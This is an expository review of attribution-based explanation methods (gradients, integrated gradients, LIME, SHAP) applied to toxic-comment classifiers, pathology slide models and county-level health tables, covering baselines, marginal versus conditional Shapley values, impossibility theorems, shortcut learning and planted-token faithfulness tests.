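# Choosing explanation methods for text, pathology-image and population-data models

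## Three kinds of model and what an explanation should show

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out what information a trained machine-learning model uses to produce an output. Nobody can read the workings of a large neural network directly, because it turns input into a prediction through millions or billions of unlabelled numerical parameters. Most explanation methods produce an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one prediction. Others produce a sentence, a similar past case, or an edited input that changes the prediction.

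Researchers apply the same few explanation methods to online comments, microscope slides and county statistics. These kinds of data have little in common, and even what counts as a "part of the input" differs between them.

### From input to prediction

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The layers of the network combine these lists, so each token's numbers come to depend on the tokens around it. A classifier uses the result to assign a label, while a generative language model uses it to produce the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The running example here is a classifier that flags toxic comments. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes a version of this task. Each comment is labelled toxic or not and has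 eight marks that record whether it mentions particular identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Testers can use these marks to check accuracy for each group, which matters because earlier classifiers had learned to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of toxicity.

A pathology model starts from a whole-slide image, a scan of stained tissue that usually has billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into tiles. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* uses tiles that are 224 pixels wide and cover 256 micrometres. A pathology foundation model, a large image encoder pretrained on many slides, turns each tile into a list of numbers. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* reports that the encoder Prov-GigaPath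 was trained on 1.3 billion tiles, and that a single slide in its training data could yield 70,121 of them. A much smaller module combines the lists for all the tiles in a slide into one description, and a last layer converts that description into a diagnosis.

The running example is detecting breast cancer that has spread to a lymph node. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) includes this task among others, using 399 lymph-node slides. Each slide is labelled positive or negative, but the training data doesn't mark which tiles contain the tumour. Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning. *WILDS* has an easier version, in which the tiles come from five hospitals and each has its own label.

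A population-data model uses a table in which each row is a person or an area and each column is a variable. It predicts a risk or a rate from each row. In the running example, *Comparative Evaluation of Explainable Machine Learning Versus Linear Regression* (Hashtarkhani, White and colleagues, 2025), each row is a US county. Thirteen columns give variables such as smoking rate, median home value, air pollution and percentage of Hispanic residents, and the output is lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people. The best of the three models was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It accounted for 41.9% of the variation in mortality among the counties set aside for testing.

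### What one unit means, and to whom

Scores on single words are easy to understand. A moderator who sees that "Muslim" received the highest score in a harmless comment can tell at once what went wrong. But words also work in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence. A high score on "Rodney" does not show that the match between the name in the claim and the name in the evidence mattered. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

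Most people cannot interpret a tile showing a quarter of a millimetre of stained tissue, so a heatmap over a slide is an explanation only for someone who could have read the slide anyway. Even for that reader, it is incomplete. Finzel (2024), who worked on explanations for colon cancer slides, points out in *Human-Centered Explanations* that highlighting cannot express absence and conveys spatial relations poorly. A colon tumour counts as stage 2 if it invades the muscle of the intestine. The evidence is the contact between the two tissues, which a sentence would convey but colouring both of them does not.

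Each column in a table has a name, which makes its score look easier to interpret than it is. Columns are often correlated. Counties with expensive houses, for example, tend to have more graduates and fewer smokers, so a score for "median home value" may reflect those differences rather than house prices. When each row is a county, the columns also describe groups, so "percentage Hispanic" describes the county's population and not any one person's ethnicity.

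The readers of these explanations also differ. Finzel divides them into experts, who want to check a model against what they already know, novices, who want to learn the subject from it, and developers, who understand the algorithm but not the domain. A pathologist is an expert in this sense and can reject a heatmap that highlights a pen mark. Hashtarkhani and colleagues address their county ranking to policymakers, practitioners and researchers, who cannot check it as quickly because nearly every column in the table could plausibly influence lung cancer.

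### Three questions

People look to an explanation to learn what information the model used, whether using it was legitimate, and what causes the outcome in the world. An explanation method alone addresses only the first question, and much confusion in the applied literature comes from reading its output as an answer to the third.

Researchers can test an answer to the first question by covering the highlighted tissue and checking whether the prediction changes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) calls this property "causal validity", meaning that the highlighted tissue affects the model's output, not that it causes the disease. The paper distinguishes this from whether the highlighted region makes clinical sense to a pathologist, and from whether a hospital can defend using the tool, which requires evidence about validation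 and fairness to patient subgroups.

Whether a feature is legitimate to use depends on the purpose. The percentage of Hispanic residents may well help to forecast which counties will have few lung cancer deaths. Whether an agency should use the same feature to allocate screening money is a decision about fairness and policy that attribution scores cannot settle.

For the third question, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulated population in which they had set every cause themselves. Smoking raised blood pressure, which led to kidney disease. Age led to kidney disease too. Diabetes led both to kidney disease and to a prescription for insulin, while insulin had no effect on the kidneys. They then trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, with smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin as inputs and diabetes left out. It predicted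 well: given one patient with the disease and one without, it ranked the right one higher 80% of the time. But the Shapley values (SHAP), a widely used kind of attribution, looked like this:

- Insulin came first, because it stood in for the missing diabetes column.
- Smoking came last. Once the model had blood pressure, smoking added little.
- Higher age lowered the predicted risk, the reverse of the true effect. Age and kidney disease both bring people into hospital, so among inpatients the young ones are more likely to be there for their kidneys.

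The scores accurately reflected patterns in the data, but a doctor who took them as advice would stop the insulin.

With real data, nobody has a list of true causes to compare against, and it is easy to mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the third. Hashtarkhani and colleagues write of possible "protective effects" of home values and of a larger Hispanic population. In their limitations, they correctly warn against the ecological fallacy, the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. Given that warning, there is very little support for describing these effects as protective.

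In *Modeling Drug Overdose Mortality Levels Using Social Vulnerability Indicators in U.S. Counties*, Guo, Liu and Noor-E-Alam (2026) handled a similar table more carefully. They used SHAP to describe which indicators their model relied on and declined to read the values as causal effects. To address the causal question, they separately estimated how overdose deaths vary with a county's overall social vulnerability after adjusting for population, region, economic type and other characteristics. This assumes that the adjustment covers the common causes of vulnerability and overdose. Even if that holds, the estimate compares counties at different ranks and does not predict the effect of lowering one county's score.

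### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one good

A local explanation covers one case, such as a single comment, slide or county. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole set of cases. Analysts often build global explanations from local ones. The county ranking, with smoking at the top, comes from computing SHAP values for each county and averaging their absolute values. This averaging can hide a variable that matters a great deal in a few counties.

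Explanations also differ in when they arise. Some are built in, because the model's own structure can be read. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) deliberately uses text classifiers of this kind, with a single weight for each word or two-word phrase, so that anyone can look up what a word contributes. Other explanations come from a separate procedure, such as SHAP, applied to a finished model. Built-in explanations need no approximation, but the models that provide them can be less accurate. In the county study, linear regression accounted for 31.2% of the variation, compared with 41.9% for the random forest. Carriero and colleagues note that a decision tree or a regression with hundreds of inputs can be too complex for anyone to understand, which blurs the distinction between the two kinds. They also note that even a fully transparent model gives no causal information if it learned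 from correlations.

Two standards for judging an explanation recur throughout this field. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a system whose second component, trained on human-written justifications, writes one for each prediction. This component's justifications will sound reasonable whatever the classifier did. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Such an explanation makes readers more confident without telling them anything about how the model reached its prediction.

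An explanation that is faithful but looks wrong can be useful. If a faithful heatmap highlights the edge of a slide, it shows that the model is relying on something it shouldn't. But an odd-looking explanation doesn't prove that the model is bad. In the kidney simulation, the sign of the age effect contradicted medical knowledge but was correct for the patients in that hospital. Sun treats usefulness as a third standard, since an explanation can be faithful and readable without helping anyone make a better decision.

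### Shortcuts, and why held-out accuracy misses them

A shortcut is a pattern that the model was not meant to use. It predicts the label in the training data but may fail on other data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When the stars and moons swapped corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use their positions instead of their shapes.

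Each of the three kinds of data has its own version:

- **Text.** Verma examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles come from one news agency. The name Reuters appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- **Pathology.** Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every encoder it evaluated represents the hospital to a large extent. If most of the cancer slides come from one hospital, a model can learn the hospital.
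- **Population data.** The simulated kidney model's rule that older patients have lower risk works among inpatients and would fail in the general population.

Unintended information is the wider category and includes anything a model uses that its builders did not mean it to use, whether or not it harms accuracy. Using insulin as a stand-in for diabetes would be an example if the builders had wanted the model to rely on causes. Insulin may still be a good predictor wherever doctors prescribe it to diabetics.

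The standard check on a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This catches memorisation, since a model that has only stored its training examples will do badly on new ones, but it cannot catch a shortcut. Verma represents an article as a pair (*s*, *c*), where *s* is the publisher's style and *c* is the content that bears on truth, with *y* as the label. The mutual information *I*(*s*; *y*), which measures how much the style reveals about the label, is far higher in the collection than in the world. A random split leaves it equally high in both parts, so a rule that uses only *s* scores about the same on each. By the figures above, the rule "real if it mentions Reuters, otherwise fake" would be right on about 99.6% of the articles in both the training and test parts.

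Exposing the shortcut requires data in which the pattern no longer predicts the label. Verma removed the agency's name and two other giveaways, but the classifier still scored 0.98 out of 1 on held-out articles because the house style remained. Testing on articles from a different period barely changed the score, as expected, since style still predicts the label across periods in this collection. On an independent set of fact-checked political claims, the same classifier and two others fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop, since short claims differ from full articles in many ways, but little of the original 0.98 can have reflected truthfulness.

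The lymph-node tiles give a cleaner comparison, because the task stays fixed while the hospital changes. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the benchmark's 33,560 held-out tiles as coming from the same 30 slides as the training tiles. A network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) classified 96.6% of such tiles correctly, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of tiles from two hospitals absent from its training. The drop proves that something the network relied on did not carry over to those hospitals, but not what it was. Staining is the most likely cause, though the patients differ too.

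The problem is harder to see in tables, because rows look independent when they are not. *Estimating Life Expectancy in the U.S* reports that its model explained 81% of the variation on test data, but acknowledges that the same county could appear in training for one year and in testing for another. Life expectancy barely changes from year to year, so a model that can recognise a county from its other columns can largely predict its life expectancy from the years it was trained on. The lung cancer study used each county once but split the counties at random, so its test measures how well the model predicts for counties near those it was trained on.

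Explanations have this weakness too when researchers check them on the same kind of data. Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 pathology studies and found that most validated their explanations on slides from the institution that supplied the training set.

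## What attribution scores measure in text, images and tables

Most attribution scores describe a comparison. A score for the word "Muslim" in a harmless comment reflects how the model's output differs with and without the word, so whoever computes the score has to choose a baseline, which is the input or distribution of inputs that represents the word's absence. Changing the baseline can change the scores even when the model and the prediction stay the same. With almost any baseline, the most popular methods are also unreliable for answering some questions about a model.

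### Four ways to compute a score

In the formulas below, *f* is the model, *x* is the input to explain, *x*ᵢ is its *i*th part (a token, a pixel or a column), *b* is the baseline and *s*ᵢ is the score of part *i*.

The cheapest method, gradient times input, multiplies each part by a slope:

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

The slope ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, also called the gradient, is the rate at which the output changes when *x*ᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. For the linear model 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the slopes are 3 and 2, and multiplying each input by its slope gives scores of 3*x*₁ and 2*x*₂. For text models, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each of a token's numbers by its slope and adds the products to get one score per token. An input equal to zero always scores zero, so zero is the unstated baseline.

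Slope-based scores are limited because the slope describes the function at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope and the score are both zero, although the output would fall to 0 if *x* fell to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope at many points. The analyst chooses a baseline, moves from *b* to *x* in *m* equal steps, records the slope at each step, averages the slopes and multiplies by the distance travelled:

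*s*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × Σ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m*

With *b* = 0 in the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the whole change in output. In general the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property called completeness, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough and advise checking the sum.

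LIME needs no slopes, so it works on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They then make thousands of variants by removing random pieces, run the model on each variant, and fit a small linear model *g* that predicts the output from which pieces are left. The fit minimises

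Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]², summed over all variants *z*

Here *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which pieces the variant *z* still has. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the variant and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. To keep the result readable, LIME lets only a fixed number of them be nonzero.

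Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players. The analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output changes when input *i* appears, and averages that change over every possible order:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*d*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)], summed over all *d*! orders

There are *d* inputs, which can appear in *d*! orders. *P* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in a given order, and *v*(*P*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *P* are known. Each additional input doubles the number of possible sets. The 13 columns of the lung cancer table give 8,192 sets, which is manageable, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, SHAP tools sample sets or orders, or use the structure of decision trees.

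Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total.
- Interchangeable inputs score the same.
- An input that never changes *v* scores zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

This proof, which people often cite as a reason to trust SHAP, takes *v* as given, but a trained model doesn't come with one. As *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* points out, most models cannot run on a subset of their inputs, so someone has to choose a rule for filling in the missing values. Integrated gradients also had a uniqueness proof. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the original claim, and it proves four replacements under different conditions.

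Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values assign ½ to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, acknowledge that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

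### What stands for absence

In text, deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, as when "She is a Muslim" becomes "She is a". The change in a classifier's output then reflects both the broken sentence and the missing word. Bastings and colleagues list the usual alternatives, which are to replace the word's vector with zeros or with the average of all word vectors, or to replace the word with a special token that means "unknown" or "masked". The zeros don't correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the choice, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small values in their vectors. An analyst can also substitute another word, such as "teacher". This keeps the grammar, but the score then measures the difference between "Muslim" and "teacher".

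Another approach is to train the model on inputs with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model that learned by filling in masked tokens, so a masked position is an ordinary input for it. Most text classifiers in use did not learn their task this way.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, since it shows no objects. The factor (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) then gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the model uses it. This is a problem for stained slides, where cell nuclei are among the darkest things in the image and empty glass is the brightest. A black image also may not be neutral for the model. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched for masks that would raise an image classifier's confidence and found that the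 same procedure could produce the target prediction from an all-black input. They used ordinary photographs, but there is no reason to expect a pathology model to handle blacked-out tiles any better, since those tiles don't show tissue either.

Blurring the region, or having a generative model paint plausible tissue into it (inpainting), keeps the image closer to the training data and is usually the better choice for slides. It also changes what the score measures. Blurring removes the shapes of cells but leaves the overall colour, so it cannot show whether the model relies on the stain. LIME likewise cannot explain an effect that covers the whole picture, such as a hospital's staining. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch carries the sepia tone, so no set of patches can explain the label. Removing whole tiles is easier,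 because a model that pools tiles can process a slide with one tile fewer, and everything left is real tissue.

Tables have no obvious blank value. A zero in the column "median home value", for example, would mean that houses are free. SHAP tools therefore replace the values of removed columns with what *To trust or not to trust an explanation* calls "background values", typically taken from other rows of the data, and average the model's outputs. If the tool draws these values without regard to the columns it has kept, it can produce impossible combinations, such as a waist of 130 centimetres with a body mass index of 17. The training data contain no such combinations, so training does not constrain the model's output for them, but that output still enters the score.

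Sarpong and Commey generalise the point in a taxonomy of attribution methods whose scores add up to a total. They sort the methods by five choices, which users seldom see:

- the value function, which defines what it means for an input to be missing (the *v* in Shapley values)
- the reference, their word for the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, which is a straight line in integrated gradients
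- the distribution of altered inputs, as in LIME
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass a fixed quantity of credit backwards through a network's layers

Their running example is the model *x*₁ × *x*₂ with both inputs equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second input differs from the baseline. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a study should state the ones it made. This seems right, because readers can't interpret a SHAP chart without knowing its value function.

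### One model, two sets of scores

For tables, the value function causes the most trouble, and a very small model shows why. Suppose a model receives two inputs, waist circumference (*x*₁) and body mass index (*x*₂), but computes *f* = *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. Both inputs are standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The person in this example has a value of 2 on both.

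When *x*₁ is unknown, the analyst has to average over its possible values, and there are two ways to do it. Marginal averaging, which many papers call "interventional", draws *x*₁ from the whole population, whatever *x*₂ is. The average is 0. Conditional averaging, also called "observational", draws *x*₁ only from people whose *x*₂ is 2. If the two inputs are jointly normal, such people have an average *x*₁ of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The value functions are then:

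| Known inputs | Output with marginal averaging | Output with conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. Under marginal averaging, *x*₁ adds 2 in both orders, so its score is 2. The other input adds nothing in either order, so its score is 0.

Under conditional averaging, *x*₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is the mean, 1.2. Input *x*₂ adds 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.8. Both pairs of scores add up to 2, as completeness requires, but conditional averaging gives two fifths of the credit to *x*₂, which the model never uses.

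The more strongly two inputs are correlated, the more credit conditional averaging shifts from the input the model uses to the one it ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme example in which the two inputs are always equal and the credit is split evenly between them.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over these two averages began with SHAP. According to Janzing and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated them with marginal averages, assuming that the inputs are independent. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional averages more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was unnecessary because the marginal average was already the correct one.

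Their argument distinguishes a person's real waist size from the number in the model's input cell. Real waist size and body mass index are biologically linked, but the program accepts any pair of numbers in the two cells. To find out what one cell contributes to the output, an analyst fixes its value and lets the others vary as they normally would. This is an intervention in the sense used in the study of causation, and the resulting average output is the marginal average. Because the argument concerns only the model's inputs and output, it neither requires nor provides knowledge of causes outside the computer.

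Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured conditional averaging for risk management, because marginal averaging evaluates the model on combinations of inputs for which no data exist and can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) also argues that being "true to the model" takes the model out of its context, which is a poor way to assess what it will do to a real population.

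*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes a compromise in which the right average depends on the use. The paper tests each average on a case chosen to suit it.

For the first case, they trained a model on data from a lending site to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This confirms that marginal scores describe the model, but the result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, the marginal score is *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight and *μ*ᵢ its average, and that is exactly how much the model's raw score falls when the feature moves to its average.

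The second case used gene activity from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had dropped, which would help a biologist looking for candidates to test in the laboratory. However, marginal scores achieved the same gain when the researchers used a less sparse linear model, which spread weight across the correlated genes.

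They also trained a mortality model on 25,535 people from a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional scores still attributed part of the prediction to it. They suggest this could help fairness checks by exposing a model that depends on a forbidden variable through its proxies, but note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

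*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy", and reports its own fairness test on US census data both ways. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, though, when the question is what information a model used. Body mass index can get a conditional score of 0.8 whether the model uses it or ignores it. Conditional scores also depend on an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is hard to obtain for a table with many columns.

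The same trade-off affects images, because inpainting is a form of conditional averaging. If the generative model can redraw the tumour from the surrounding tissue, the prediction won't change, and the tumour will look unimportant even though the model being explained relies on it.

Even marginal scores do not show that an input is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in another input. Suppose that tumour tissue looks darker, and that some slides are darker because the laboratory used more stain. A good model would subtract the stain level from the darkness, so stain level would have a large weight and a large score even if it were the same on average in healthy and diseased tissue. Shapley values of both kinds, LIME, integrated gradients and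 plain gradients all assign importance to suppressors. These scores describe the model correctly, but it would be wrong to read them as signs of disease.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested whether explanations work backwards from the output instead of reflecting how the input led to it, a related problem they call explanatory inversion. They added a feature at test time that was correlated with the model's output, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image with one of the labels. The model had not learned to use this feature, so a good explanation should ignore it. On synthetic tables, images and texts, LIME, SHAP and other methods often shifted attribution towards it.

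The idea is sound, and the conditional score for *x*₂ above is a clean instance of it. The measurement is less convincing. Tan and colleagues combine two quantities into an inversion score:

inversion score = √{[*R*² + (1 − *F*)²] / 2}

*F* measures faithfulness by comparing the scores with the effect of altering each input. *R* is the correlation between changes in an input's score and changes in the output as that input varies. But in a linear model a correct marginal score changes exactly in step with the output, so *R* is 1 and the inversion score is 0.71 out of 1 even with perfect faithfulness. The paper is also inconsistent about *R*, at one point treating a high value as a sign of less inversion. The paper's correction alters each input slightly without changing the prediction and lowers scores that fluctuate. It reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average on the synthetic data.

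### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in *PNAS*) showed that choosing a baseline carefully does not solve every problem. The paper examined whether a score can reveal what the model would do if an input changed somewhat, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the model reacts at all to the watermark on an X-ray.

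Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The first assumption is that the input can vary and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes being considered. The second is that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near *x* and be piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition.

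A case with one input shows how the proof works. Two lending models each give an applicant a 50% chance of approval based on income alone. Near the applicant's income, the chance of approval rises with income in the first model and falls in the second. The curves can take any shape far from that income, so both can average 30% over the baseline population. Completeness then forces the score for income to be 50% − 30% = +20 percentage points in both models, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether earning more would help or hurt. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

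Under the general theorem, for any behaviour near *x* and any score, the family contains a model with both. Consider a rule that uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". Its sensitivity is the share of cases of one behaviour that it is guaranteed to identify correctly, and its specificity is the same share for the other behaviour. By the theorem, the two add up to at most 1, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

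SHAP and integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows that meeting them makes the scores uninformative about local changes. Sarpong and Commey misstate this result when they summarise it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether a guarantee that fails in the worst case still holds for the models people train in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, moved single inputs by up to a tenth of their range, and compared each network's response with the one inferred from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the networks were nearly linear there. On images, no method consistently beat guessing. The image tests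 scored single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about heatmaps that mark whole regions of tissue.

The theorems don't cover every case. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and its score of zero on the function that flattens out is correct for small changes around *x* = 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. This favours scoring phrases over words, and regions over pixels.

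### Asking the model directly

If the question is what the model would do with a changed input, the analyst can change the input and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for a precisely stated question. To find out whether a model reacts to an input within a given range, they try *n* random values from that range and look for a change in the output. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real reaction with a probability of at least

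1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

Here δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. For a 5% range, a 1% change in output and *L* = 1, five runs are enough to detect a reaction to a single input 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a reaction more than 90% of the time.

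Many practical questions are about one specific change to the input, so answering them takes less computation than that. A moderator can replace "Muslim" with "Christian" in a comment and see whether the toxicity score changes. A pathologist can have a pen mark painted out of a slide. An analyst can raise a county's smoking rate by two points and hold the other twelve columns fixed. Each test takes two runs of the model, and colleagues can see the chosen replacement and object to it. The result applies only to that change in that case.

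Direct tests require someone to choose what to test. Nobody can test every combination of words, regions or columns, so attribution scores are still useful for suggesting candidates. Researchers can measure how often those suggestions are right by planting a known shortcut in the training data and checking whether the scores highlight it.

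## Experiments that test explanations of text models

Real comments and reviews come with no record of which words a classifier used, so nobody can tell whether an explanation of its decision is correct. Experimenters therefore make a known change, such as planting a token that decides the label, adding a hint to a question, or switching off a feature inside the network, and then check whether the explanation reflects it.

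### Planted tokens

Word highlights need such a test because the methods that produce them contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues give the example of four methods explaining the same prediction about a film review. The word "eastwood" had the highest score of any word under one gradient method, the lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on people's names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

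Their protocol runs as follows:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it, such as "#0" and "#1", that never occur in the real data.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label as the shortcut dictates. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
4. Check that the first model learned the shortcut by testing both on new texts that all contain it.
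5. Rank the tokens in each text by attribution score and see how near the top the planted ones come.

They planted three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the second and third types, they also added just one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no token was informative on its own.

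The experiment used classifiers based on BERT, then a standard language model to adapt for such tasks, and on the LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. The texts were single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic (Toxicity). Models trained on the enlarged data labelled at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. Only the planted tokens could account for the difference, so a faithful explanation had to rank them first.

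Precision is the share of planted tokens that appear in the top rank for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two ranks for the others. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. Integrated gradients used a mask token as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered texts per explanation.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
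|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The method that performed best on BERT is very simple. A token's gradient is a list of slopes, and the method takes the length of that list as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares). Averaging the slopes fails because positive and negative ones cancel. An earlier team that used averages found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. The length is never negative, so it shows that a token mattered but not which label it favoured.

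The choice of baseline affected the results as much as the choice of method. On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same scores as gradient times input to two decimals on every test. Using the mask token as the baseline instead raised integrated gradients' precision for single tokens in IMDB from 0.59 to 0.99.

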